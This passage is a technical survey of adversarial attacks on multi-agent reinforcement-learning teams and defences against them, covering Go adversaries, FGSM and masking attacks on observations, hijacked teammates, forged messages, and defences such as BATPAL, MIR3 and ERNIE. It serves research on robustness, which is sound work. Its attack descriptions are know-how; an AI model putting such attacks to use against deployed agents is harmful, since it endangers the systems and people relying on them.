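At 4,096 visits, the defences made attacks harder. A successful attack took between 3,671 and 7,337 days in total, up from 2,223, and the attackers won less often. At 512 visits, the gain is hard to see. The first outsider needed fewer days than the original attack on undefended KataGo. Attackers who could build on earlier work sometimes needed fewer than 300 additional days.

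Patching a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the defended networks took 282 days, while training the attackers took 5,114. A defender who can update the policy quickly may therefore keep up with known attacks, but finding them in advance means doing the search as well. Counting the attackers, the final network took about 6,600 more days of compute than the original, and an outsider beat it at 512 visits using 1,401.

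Many defenders can't update quickly. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it, which gives an attacker a fixed target and plenty of time. Training their adversaries took less than 3% as many steps as training the victim, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

Attackers can also develop more efficient methods after the defence is in place. PA-AD took fewer training steps and less running time than the previous learned attacker, and did more damage in most tasks. Once someone has found a successful attack, others may be able to use it too. In Go, a human expert learned several of the new attacks by studying the adversaries' games, then used them to beat the defended networks without computer assistance.

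## Why does training on perturbed data fail to generalise?

Researchers have several explanations for why a team of agents that withstands the attacks it was trained on fails against other attacks. Some rest on proofs about toy problems, some on measurements, and some are guesses that fit the results. More than one explanation can apply to the same failure.

### Random noise rarely points in the harmful direction

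The robot that waits when d = o₁ − 2o₂ + 0.5o₃ is positive shows how noise differs from a calculated change. With d = 0.3, the FGSM change of 0.1 per entry always makes the robot go. Suppose a developer instead adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry, as Lee and colleagues did in their noise training. The resulting noise in d has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(1² + 2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.229

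To flip the action, the noise has to lower d by 0.3, or 1.31 standard deviations, which happens about 9.5% of the time. (This is far more often than for noise capped at ±0.1 per entry, because Gaussian noise moves some entries further than that.)

The gap between directed and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows. If a policy has n inputs with the same weight w, a directed change moves d by εnw, because the changes to all the entries move d in the same direction. Random changes partly cancel out, so noise of scale ε moves d by only about ε√n·w, which is smaller by a factor of √n. For the 80 entries that a marine observes on the map 8m, the directed change equals about nine standard deviations of the noise. Noise would produce a change that large about twice in 10¹⁹ tries, so it is very unlikely to do so in the ten million steps of training.

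A policy can therefore look safe after noise training but still be vulnerable to a directed attack. Suppose training widens the policy's margin until noise flips the action only once in 1,000 tries. The margin is then about 3.1 standard deviations of the noise, and a directed attack with ε = 0.035 is enough to flip the action.

This calculation is exact for a weighted sum, but neural networks behave only approximately like one. The gap measured in trained teams is smaller. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, compared random noise with perturbations from a trained attacker. The table shows the average reward per episode in cooperative navigation, the task with three landmarks, where values closer to zero are better. MADDPG is an older method for training teams, and M3DDPG is its robust variant.

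| Algorithm | No perturbation | Random noise | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |

The trained attacker reduced the teams' reward by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the noise did, and it was also more harmful in the three other tasks. The gap may be modest partly because the attacker had learned against a different team, so its perturbations weren't tailored to the weaknesses of these policies. Both the attacker and the noise could also change an entry by up to 1, and even random changes that large do a lot of harm.

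The difference between directed and random perturbations cannot fully explain the failure to generalise. FGSM training uses directed perturbations, yet it gave QMIX teams almost no protection against the interaction-breaking attack. Training on random noise, however, helped against FGSM.

### Too many combinations of victims

The simple forms of augmentation that Lee and colleagues tested alter one agent at a time. An attacker who can reach up to four of the eight marines on 8m has many more options at each step:

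1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163

If an attacker can target up to four of eight agents at each step, there are 163 possible sets of victims, including the empty set. Training with at most one victim per step leaves out 154 of them. If the attacker can also choose whether to alter each victim's observation, its action or both, there are 7,459 possible attacks per step. Over four steps, there are about 706 million sequences of victim sets, without counting the types of attack.

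The counts are simple arithmetic, but the claim that they explain the failures is a conjecture. A network can handle some combinations that weren't in its training data. Marines that share a network and learn to cope with a false reading in one position will often cope with it in another.

Training can cover all 163 sets of victims on 8m, though not all the sequences. IBAL, the defence that trains on the interaction-breaking attack, draws a new group of victims for each game, with every size from zero to four equally likely. If a game lasted 100 steps, ten million steps of training would amount to 100,000 games, and each group of four would come up nearly 300 times on average.

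Kazari and Dán similarly suggest that agents trained against a single attacker meet only variations of one attack and overfit to it, so they misread a teammate who misbehaves in some other way. Such agents may do worse than the minimum that worst-case training is supposed to guarantee.

They also prove a result that supports part of this argument. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be two policies that an attacker could impose on the same victim, and let V₁ and V₂ be the returns of the team when the other agents play as usual. If the agents can observe the state and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

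average D_KL(ρ₁ ‖ ρ₂) ≥ ½(1 − γ)²(V₁ − V₂)²

With γ = 0.99 and returns that differ by 50, the divergence is at least 0.125, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 26% of the time. Two attacks of very different severity must therefore make the victim behave differently, so a team trained only against mild attacks will see unfamiliar behaviour from the victim under a severe one. The theorem doesn't determine how badly the team will respond.

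### Noise blurs information, but masking removes it

A noisy reading still contains some information about the true value. If an entry stays constant for 16 steps and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of the readings has an error of only about 0.025. An agent with memory can learn to average readings this way. If an attacker sets the entry to zero at every step, averaging doesn't help because the readings contain no information about the true value.

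Lee and colleagues base their masking attack on a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality:

I(f(X); Y | Z) ≤ I(X; Y | Z)

Here, X is what an agent observes, Y is what its teammates do, and f is any alteration of the observation. Altering X cannot add information about Y, and replacing X with a constant removes all of that information.

The best response to missing information can be quite different from the best response to noise. Suppose a robot reaches a narrow aisle that another robot occupies half the time. The reward is 1 for entering a free aisle, −4 for entering an occupied one, and 0 for waiting. The robot's sensor shows 1 when the aisle is occupied and 0 when it is free.

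If noise makes the sensor wrong 10% of the time, entering on a reading of 0 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, so the robot should trust its sensor. If an attacker masks the sensor so that it always shows 0, entering earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 on average, and the robot should always wait. A robot trained only with noise will instead enter every time. More training with noise won't help, because it rewards the robot for entering when the sensor shows 0.

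StarCraft units face a similar problem, because zeros in the entries for a teammate normally mean that the teammate is dead or out of sight. A team that can't see its own members needs a different strategy, such as one based on fixed roles, rather than a steadier version of its old one.

The inequality is proved, but the evidence that missing information explains the StarCraft failures is mixed. When Lee and colleagues replaced IBAL's masking with noise or FGSM, the teams became less robust. They suggest that noise and FGSM preserve some information about teammates, so cooperation breaks down less fully in training. However, the teams trained with noise won most of their games.

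### Attacks lead the team into unfamiliar situations

A wrong move changes the next state and therefore everything the team observes afterwards. After several wrong moves, the team may be in a position that never came up in training, where its policies are unreliable even if the attack has stopped.

Perturbing agents during play gives them some practice in recovering, but mostly from brief interference. An attacker who sticks to one victim perturbs it ten times in a row in every game. If training on 8m picks a random victim at each step, the chance that it picks a given marine ten times in a row is (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion, so this would probably not happen to any of the eight marines in ten million steps of training.

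Lee and colleagues give this unfamiliarity as a motivation for their attack. When coordination partly fails, they argue, agents face patterns of interaction they rarely met in training. The explanation is plausible, and the calculation shows how rare long attacks are in this kind of training, but neither establishes how much of the damage comes from unfamiliarity. A direct test would measure how far the states a team visits under attack are from those in its training data, and check whether the team plays worse as that distance grows.

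Poor value estimates can make recovery harder. An algorithm such as QMIX has little reason to estimate the value of bad actions accurately, as long as it ranks the best action first. Monotonic mixing can make these estimates worse. Take the earlier game in which two agents earn 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they differ. For B to be each agent's preferred action, monotonic mixing can't score "both A" above either of the mismatches. If all four outcomes count equally in training, the closest fit is therefore

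- 8 for "both B"
- (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.33 for each of the other three outcomes.

This does no harm while both agents choose B. But if an attacker forces one agent to choose A, the other should also switch to A to earn 2 instead of 1, and the estimates no longer show that difference.

The same errors can weaken a value-minimising attack, because the action with the lowest estimated value may not be the most harmful one. A team that trains against such an attack gets less practice against harmful actions than its developer intended.

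Monotonic mixing is at most part of the problem, though. MAPPO doesn't use it, and undefended MAPPO teams did about as badly as QMIX teams under the interaction-breaking attack. FGSM training protected MAPPO better than QMIX, as one would expect if QMIX's estimates made things worse, but those tests involved few games.

### Robustness to one attack can conflict with robustness to another

Research on images suggests a limit that more varied training data may not overcome, even though such data might fix all the problems so far. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation must reduce robustness to another. They found similar trade-offs on two standard image datasets, where networks trained against several attacks at once were less robust to each attack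 than networks trained against that attack alone.

Such a conflict can arise for a robot with 80 sensor entries. One strong entry reads 1 if the aisle ahead is blocked and −1 if it is clear. The other 79 are faint and read 0.05 or −0.05. One attacker can shift every entry by up to 0.1, enough to reverse all the faint entries but not the strong one. Another attacker can change only one entry, but by any amount, so it can reverse the strong entry.

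A robot can withstand the small shifts by relying on the strong entry, or the single large change by relying on the faint entries, but it cannot withstand both. A blocked aisle under small shifts and a clear aisle under a single large change can produce the same observation, with the strong entry at 1 and all the faint ones at −0.05. Whatever the robot does in response will be wrong in one of the two cases, however it was trained.

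Han and colleagues give an example of such a conflict in a team of two agents playing a game with two states. The team earns 1 in state 1 if the agents choose the same action, and in state 2 if they choose different actions. Choosing the same action moves the game to the other state, while choosing different actions keeps it in the current one.

With accurate observations, the agents should match in state 1 and differ in state 2. If an attacker swaps the two states in both agents' observations, they should do the opposite. Memory doesn't help them tell whether the states have been swapped, because matching always changes the state they see and differing never does, with or without the swap. They could detect the attack only from the reward, which agents don't usually observe after training.

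A conflict between perturbations has therefore been proved for toy problems and measured in image recognition, but it remains a conjecture for larger teams. FGSM training lowered the win rate against EGA on two of the six StarCraft maps, though the results for single maps are too noisy to conclude much from. IBAL teams performed well against every attack in that comparison, so any conflict between those attacks was too weak to prevent broad protection.

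### Is there always a best robust policy?

The two-state game comes from a wider study by Han and colleagues of what a defender can achieve. They define a state-adversarial Markov game, which extends the SA-MDP to a team with a shared reward. Each agent has its own attacker that knows the true state and can show the agent any state from a permitted set. The agent chooses its action using only the current state it is shown. For any fixed team policy, a most harmful set of attackers exists.

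As with a single agent, however, there may be no policy that does at least as well as every other from every starting state. The table shows the worst-case returns in the two-state game when γ is 0.99 and the attackers can show either state at any time.

| Team's policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in one state, differ in the other | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
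| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

To be sure of earning 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions whatever they are shown. But then they earn nothing from state 1, where random choices would have earned them 50.

Han and colleagues therefore propose the weaker goal of maximising the average worst-case return over a given distribution of starting states. They prove that a policy that achieves this always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. This follows because the worst-case return varies continuously with the policy's probabilities, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. The best policy depends on where the game starts, so the agents should always differ if it always starts in state 2 and always match if it always starts in state 1.

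It is less certain whether there is always an equilibrium, in which no agent or attacker can do better by changing only its own policy, whatever the true state. Han and colleagues state that there isn't always one, but their example doesn't show this. In it, two agents who choose at random are already in equilibrium, because neither alone can change the chance of a match.

A simpler example supports their conclusion. A single agent is in one of two states, which never changes. State 1 rewards action A, state 2 rewards action B, and the attacker can show the agent either state. In state 1, the agent could always choose A and collect every reward, so an equilibrium must give it every reward there. At equilibrium, the attacker also can't reduce that reward by changing which state it shows, so the agent must choose A whichever state it is shown. By the same reasoning, state 2 requires the agent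 to choose B whichever state it is shown. It can't do both, so there is no equilibrium.

This example also casts doubt on a theorem by He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, a paper from largely the same group. They state that an equilibrium always exists under five assumptions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- The sets of states and actions are finite.
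- The rules for rewards and transitions don't change over time.
- All agents share one reward function.
- In each true state, the attacker's actions correspond one-to-one to the false states it can show.

The single-agent example meets all five conditions, so the theorem seems to need another. The likely gap is that the proof finds an equilibrium in a separate two-player game for each true state, but the agent doesn't know the true state, so it can't switch between the solutions. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes the existence result as conditional but repeats the claim that the whole game is equivalent to a two-player one.

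Han and colleagues prove a narrower result that avoids this problem. If the attacker follows a fixed rule that maps each true state to a distinct false state, the game becomes an ordinary Markov game with relabelled states. The one-to-one assumption of He and colleagues is weaker, since it lets an attacker show the same false state in two true states.

Some games do have an equilibrium. In the two-state game, the agents can earn 50 by choosing actions at random, whether or not they are attacked. The best policy earns 100 when there is no attack. He et al. tested their learning algorithm on a variant in which the state changes only when the team earns a reward. Choosing at random is also worth 50 in that variant, and the algorithm's value estimates settled at 49.99.

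These theorems provide little evidence about neural networks trained on StarCraft. They assume that an agent sees the entire state when there is no attacker, whereas a marine sees only its surroundings. Han and colleagues also consider only agents without memory, though He and colleagues extend their analysis to agents that remember a fixed number of steps. In the examples, the attacker can make either state look like the other, which may be impossible for an attacker who can shift each entry of an observation by at most 0.1.

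Training can also miss a robust policy that exists. Kazari and Dán point out that the optimisation problem is non-convex, so gradient methods can settle on a local optimum. Training on a fixed mix of perturbations maximises average performance rather than worst-case performance. FGSM-trained teams lost to the interaction-breaking attack, but IBAL teams won most of their games under it. Good policies therefore existed that FGSM training failed to find, so the lack of an ideal policy can't explain the losses.

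## What protects better, and at what cost?

IBAL teams withstand far more than FGSM-trained ones, but Lee and colleagues still had to choose one severe attack to train on, and a real attacker may use a different one. Several other defences are designed to depend less on that choice.

### Training against attacks of graded severity

Kazari and Dán object to dataset augmentation because it relies on knowing the attacker beforehand. Training against a worst-case attacker removes that need, but it prepares the team only for attackers that try to minimise its reward. A broken robot has no aim, and a hijacker may only want the robot's cargo. Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL, trains one team against several classes of attack that differ in how much harm they do.

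In this model, at most one agent is a victim, and its teammates don't know which one it is or what the attacker wants. The attacker replaces the victim's policy with a policy ρ for the whole game. This covers attacks on observations as well as actions, since both change how the victim behaves. But in all the experiments the attacker controls the victim's actions directly, so none of them tests how a team copes with false observations.

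The severity of an attack is

η(ρ) = (V_max − V(ρ)) / (V_max − V_min)

All three values are expected returns of a reference team that trained without attacks. V_max is its return with no attack, V(ρ) is its return under the attack being measured, and V_min is its return under the most harmful attack on that victim. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, Kazari and Dán set V_max to 15.3 and V_min to 4. An attack that lowers the return to 8 then has a severity of (15.3 − 8)/(15.3 − 4), or about 0.65. BATPAL normally divides the severity scale into four equal bands, so this attack falls in the third.

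Sorting attacks by severity forces the training attacks to vary, because attacks of very different severity must make the victim behave differently. Kazari and Dán prove that sorting also limits how badly prepared the team can be, since a policy made for band k out of K earns at most (k/K)(V_max − V_min) less than the best possible response to any attacker in that band. On 2s3z, the limit is 11.3 with a single band and about 2.8 for the mildest of four bands. The proof assumes that agents see the full state and use the policy for the right band, but a real team has to guess the band.

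Training works as follows:

1. The developer trains a team with MAPPO without attacks and keeps it as the reference team.
2. In each round, the algorithm draws a victim and a severity band at random, or draws no attack.
3. The attacker for that band controls the victim in two sets of games, one with the current team and one with the reference team.
4. The attacker learns to lower the current team's return while keeping its severity, as measured on the reference team, within the band.
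5. A belief network learns to estimate, from an agent's history, which teammate is the victim and which band the attack is in. The true answer is available during training.
6. The team's policy receives this estimate as an extra input and learns from the same games.

For step 4, the attacker minimises

V₁ − λ log(V₀ − l) − λ log(h − V₀)

where V₁ is the current team's return, V₀ is the reference team's return, and l and h are the limits on V₀ for that band. The logarithms make the penalty grow without bound as the attacker nears either limit. If it strays outside, the update pushes it back towards the middle of the band. Without this constraint, all four attackers would pursue the same goal.

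In the paper's formal model, the agents' histories include rewards. A deployed team may not receive rewards, which could make the victim harder to identify.

### How BATPAL did against unseen attackers

Kazari and Dán tested ten attackers in two StarCraft battles, a foraging task and cooperative navigation. Three of the attackers were new to every team. ACT only minimises the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal, DYN-2 more so. Looking normal makes the attack less effective. On 2s3z, an undefended team won no games under ACT, 10% under DYN-1 and 38% under DYN-2.

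The table averages the results for these three attackers. The StarCraft columns show win rates in percent, and the other two show reward on a scale from 0 (the lowest in the comparison) to 100 (the highest). EIR-MAPPO infers which teammate is compromised, generalised max-min trains against an attacker that cooperates half the time, and RAP trains against a population of worst-case attackers. In the last row, each team trained against the same attacker it faced, which gives a rough upper limit.

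| Team | 2s3z | MMM | Foraging | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no defence | 16 | 45 | 28 | 58 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 39 | 72 | 24 | 49 |
| Generalised max-min | 30 | 78 | 39 | 60 |
| RAP | 38 | 80 | 23 | 13 |
| BATPAL | 65 | 88 | 49 | 73 |
| Attacker known in advance | 83 | 91 | 58 | 78 |

BATPAL beat the other defences in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and unseen attacker, but the paper's description of "almost no-regret performance" is too generous. On 2s3z under DYN-1, BATPAL won 52% of games, compared with 83% for the team that knew its attacker. On 11m, a larger battle between marines, it won only 29% against the attacker from EIR-MAPPO's training, while RAP, which hadn't trained on that attacker either, won 49%. All teams seem to have faced the same ten attackers, so the results don't show how well a new attacker would do if it trained against the finished BATPAL team.

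The paper's most direct evidence on augmentation comes from a variant that replaces BATPAL's evolving attackers with four fixed ones, drawn from the same family as ACT and DYN-1 but differing in how hard they were to detect. On 2s3z, the win rate dropped from 72% to 42% under ACT and from 52% to 14% under DYN-1. In navigation, the scores under the same two attacks dropped only from 81 to 78 and from 67 to 59. A varied set of fixed attacks was therefore a poor substitute for evolving attackers in StarCraft, but a fair one in the simpler navigation task. The variant removes both the severity bands and the attackers' ability to adapt, so it can't show which mattered more.

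The belief network also mattered. Without it, the win rate on 2s3z under ACT was 33%. Giving the policy the true victim and band instead of an estimate raised it only to 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the band describes how harmful an attack is but not what the attacker does. An estimate based on the victim's behaviour may carry some of that information.

BATPAL's success can depend heavily on the number of bands. On 2s3z under ACT, the team won 16% of games with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. On MMM, the number of bands made almost no difference. A developer has no obvious way to know in advance how much the number will matter.

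Defending against attacks on several agents at once is harder still. Kazari and Dán trained a version of BATPAL for groups of three victims on MMM, where ten agents can form 120 such groups. Under ACT, it won 32% of games with two victims and none with three. The other defences also won none with three, so perhaps no team could have won those games.

### Diverse attackers and suspicious teammates

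Yuan and colleagues developed the EGA attackers for ROMANCE, a method that trains a team against a changing selection of them. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, ROMANCE protected well against EGA but much less well against other attacks.

Kazari and Dán tested an already trained ROMANCE team on 2s3z against attackers that control one agent throughout the game. The team won 97% of games without an attack, 23% against the mildest of their four attackers, and at most 8% against the other three and the unseen attackers. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because ROMANCE trains teams to handle only a few altered actions per game. Still, the results show that training against short attacks with varied timing and victims did not prepare this team for a long one.

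RAP's results suggest that many attackers aren't enough if they all pursue the same aim. In navigation, RAP scored 57 even without an attack, while undefended MAPPO scored 99. Kazari and Dán adapted RAP from a single-agent method, which may explain part of the gap.

EIR-MAPPO, by Li and colleagues, comes from work on Byzantine faults, in which a component may behave in any way, including deceptively. Each agent keeps a belief about which teammates are compromised and adjusts its cooperation accordingly. Suppose a marine thinks there is a 10% chance that a teammate is compromised, and the teammate then walks away from the battle. If a normal marine does this in 5% of steps and a compromised one in 50%, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 53%. A second such step, if independent of the first, raises it to 92%, and the marine can stop waiting for that teammate's help.

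An attacker that walks away in only 10% of steps would look much less suspicious. After two such steps, the marine's estimated probability of an attack would be only 31% if the estimate assumed this rate. An estimate that assumed the 50% rate would still reach 92%, but the marine would see such steps far less often.

Kazari and Dán describe EIR-MAPPO as a special case of BATPAL with one type of attacker. EIR-MAPPO's lower scores therefore suggest that agents need to train with several kinds of compromised teammate as well as be able to suspect one. Suspicion can also lower scores when there is no attack, as in foraging, where EIR-MAPPO scored 59, compared with 97 for undefended MAPPO.

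### Making agents depend less on one another

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) takes the opposite approach and trains without any attackers. Its method, MIR3, replaces the reward r with

r − λ I(h; a)

where I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a robot turns left and right equally often and its history always determines which, the mutual information is one bit. If the history only shifts the odds to 90:10, it is 0.53 bits. A compromised teammate affects the others' choices through what they observe, so a looser link between histories and actions limits its influence.

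The paper proves that the expected penalised reward is a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance with performance under attack. It doesn't establish how tight the bound is, so increasing the penalised reward might not improve worst-case performance by much.

The experiments are more convincing because each finished team faces a new worst-case attacker trained against it. On six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 was more robust than the rival defences with both QMIX and MADDPG. In one battle, undefended marines followed the hostile agent forward without shooting and died, while MIR3 marines ignored it and kept concentrating their fire. When ten real robots had to gather in one place, MIR3 earned 14% more reward than the best rival defence.

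The StarCraft attacker, however, controlled an additional agent, because the team could not win if the attacker took over a unit it needed. The tests therefore show that MIR3 agents resist being misled, but not that they can make up for a lost teammate. None of the tests falsified observations directly. MIR3 also needs careful tuning. In one battle, values of λ above 0.0005 made the agents ignore useful information, and they did badly with or without an attacker.

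### Keeping the policy steady

For attacks on observations, many defences penalise a policy if a small change in its input changes its output. SA-PPO, by Zhang and colleagues, adds this penalty to the PPO training objective:

R(θ) = E[max D_KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + δ))], with the maximum over all permitted changes δ

Suppose a robot waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. If the worst permitted change to its observation shifts these to 0.85 and 0.15, the penalty is about 0.01. If it shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.23, even though the robot is still more likely to wait. Augmentation uses rewards to teach the policy how to act on an altered observation, whereas the penalty only trains it to act as it would have without the alteration, whether or not that was right.

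Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, apply such a penalty to every agent in a team. Their method, ERNIE, minimises

L(θ) + λ Σᵢ E[max D(πᵢ(oᵢ + δ), πᵢ(oᵢ))], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the ordinary training loss and D measures the difference between two outputs. Training was unstable when they treated the worst δ as fixed during each update. ERNIE therefore takes into account that δ will change when the policy's weights change.

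A separate version for action attacks penalises large changes in the team's value estimate when up to K agents switch actions. Searching for the worst switch by a single agent (K = 1) was enough to improve robustness in tests where an attacker altered a randomly chosen agent's action 3% or 5% of the time.

Bukharin and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If a change of size ε shifts the action probabilities by a total of at most Lε, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

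|V − Ṽ| ≤ 2Lε / (1 − γ)²

where V and Ṽ are the returns without and with the attack. With γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can cost more than 200. The formula already gives 200 when Lε is 0.01, for instance if one action becomes half a percentage point less likely and another half a point more likely. It is therefore informative only for extremely steady policies.

In the traffic-light experiments with ERNIE, a version that used Gaussian noise instead of the worst-case perturbation δ coped with Gaussian noise but did badly when the cars' speed changed. ERNIE itself did better under both. In Lee and colleagues' StarCraft tests, however, ERNIE and plain noise training did about equally well under every attack.

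In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared training with a penalty to other forms of training on four StarCraft maps. Their attacks altered every agent's observation at every step. The table shows average win rates in percent. ATLA and PA-AD are the two learned attacks that appeared earlier in single-agent tests.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
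|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 100 | 1 | 61 | 1 |
| FGSM | 95 | 99 | 99 | 85 |
| FGSM plus penalty | 83 | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| ATLA | 86 | 1 | 76 | 4 |
| PA-AD | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The penalty gave no extra protection here and reduced clean performance. Most of that loss came from 3m, where the penalised team won 97% of games under FGSM but only 34% without an attack. FGSM training did well even against PA-AD, which supports the earlier finding that protection against one kind of small change to observations can carry over to another. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the PA-AD attacker against each defended team, so this may not have been an adaptive test.

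Training against a learned attacker can also fail, as it did with ATLA. The attacker had so many observation entries to alter that training ran into exploding gradients, a numerical failure in which the updates become far too large.

### The path-finding study

Ahmed trained the four robots on the POGEMA grid with both perturbed inputs and penalties. The robots collected experience from clean observations, and the algorithm then altered about 30% of the stored observations with FGSM or PGD. One penalty was SA-PPO's. Another, which needed less computation, compared the policy's output on each observation with its output on a randomly altered copy. Ahmed also kept the version of the policy that did best under attack during training, even if another version earned more reward when it wasn't attacked.

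The perturbed inputs came from an attack on a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When the attack instead targeted the policy being trained, that policy's entropy fell below 0.2 nats within a few rounds. With five actions, this means choosing one of them about 96% of the time, so PPO could explore very little. Freezing the attacker kept training stable, but the perturbed inputs weren't tailored to the new policy's weaknesses. The SA-PPO penalty partly compensated, because it searched for the perturbation that most changed the current policy's output.

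Ahmed then added a term based on randomised smoothing, a technique that can certify a policy's choice of action. A smoothed policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an observation many times and takes the action the original policy chooses most often. If that action has probability p, no change to the observation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the choice. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.13. The added term, taken from a method called MACER, pushes the policy towards larger values of R.

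The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals across 21 attack settings. The last row is for a policy that Ahmed later trained for smoothness by imitating the defended policy's recorded behaviour.

| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst attack | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Perturbed inputs and penalties | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
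| The same, plus smoothing term | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
| Smoothing by later imitation | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

The two main defences recovered most of the lost success, with almost no reduction in success when there was no attack. The smoothing term's contribution is less certain because it was introduced along with 50,000 more training steps, a larger share of perturbed inputs and more encouragement to explore, and no control run included these changes without the term. The average certified radius also barely changed, which makes it doubtful that more certified smoothness caused the improvement. Three repetitions of this last stage, all starting from the same earlier training run, gave worst-case success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

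The 2.5% figure, from one-step FGSM, is also an outlier. Under PGD with the same budget of 0.20, the undefended robots reached 72.5% of their goals in the worst of five runs with different random starting points. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so FGSM may have happened to push the robots towards an especially harmful action. The fully defended robots reached 82.5% in the same test, a gain of only 10 points. With a budget of 0.30, the gain was larger, from 42.5% to 75.8%.

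The certificates guarantee little about the robots' safety. Each covers one robot's action at one step, and only if the robot uses the smoothed policy. Ahmed's robots don't use it, because smoothing cut their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The certified changes are also small. Shifting all 75 entries of an observation by 0.20 produces a change of length 0.20 × √75, or about 1.73, which is over eight times the largest average radius in the table. With σ = 0.10, 500 noise samples and 99.9% confidence, the procedure could not certify a radius above about 0.22, even if every sample led to the same action.

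The policy with the largest average radius was also the worst at finding paths, which is possible because a large radius shows that a policy's choices are steady, not that they are correct. This policy had learned from the defended policy's recorded games, then reached situations that those games didn't contain.

All the tests used four robots on 8×8 maps, and Ahmed leaves open whether the gains would hold for larger teams. Since rounding alone would undo the 0.20 attack on this grid, the results matter mainly for systems where rounding isn't possible.

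### What the defences cost

The table compares training time and clean performance with those of the undefended algorithm in the same study. Clean results are win rates or scaled rewards in percent, with the undefended result in brackets.

| Defence | Clean performance | Training time | A remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 97 (97) | 1.15 times | 9% wins under the interaction-breaking attack |
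| IBAL | 99 (97) | 1.18 times | 25% wins on 3m with one marine disabled |
| BATPAL | 98 to 100 (96 to 100) | 2.4 to 4.2 times | No wins under ACT with three victims |
| EIR-MAPPO | 59 to 98 (96 to 100) | 2.1 to 3.5 times | Attackers outside its training |
| RAP | 57 to 100 (96 to 100) | 2.0 to 3.3 times | Score of 13 in navigation under unseen attacks |
| ERNIE | 97 (97) | 1.4 to 2.6 times | 7% wins under the interaction-breaking attack |
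| MIR3 | No loss reported | 1.03 to 1.17 times | Collapses if the penalty is too strong |

The training times come from three studies that measured them differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Kazari and Dán compare total training time with the time MAPPO needs to converge, while the figures for ERNIE and MIR3 are times per round of training. Even so, MIR3 clearly needs little computing time, because it doesn't have to search for an attack. BATPAL took about 8% longer than the slowest competing method in each task, which is a modest increase given its higher scores. In most of these tests, making agents robust increased computing time far more than it reduced clean performance.

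### Detecting and repairing false messages

A defender can also filter the inputs to the team's policies without changing the policies themselves. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) did this for teams whose agents send each other messages. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network tries to reconstruct the original content of suspicious ones. Both are trained on examples in which the developer knows which messages the attacker altered. The second network is also trained on genuine messages, so that a false alarm does little harm.

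The filter worked well against the attacker it was trained against. In a traffic simulation with one junction, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In a game where three predators must cooperate to catch prey, the attack cut the team's return by 33–40%, and the filter recovered most of the loss.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The predators' return fell again, by about 30% in one version of the game and 20% in the other. The filter had learned to recognise one attacker's messages, much as an augmented policy learns to handle one kind of perturbation.

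One defence is to train a growing population of attackers and filters, each new one against a mixture of its existing opponents. In the predator game, this raised the defender's expected return from 40.7 to 41.8 in the easier version and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the harder one. The gains in two StarCraft battles were 8% and 9%. These gains are modest for a method that must train many attackers and filters instead of one of each.
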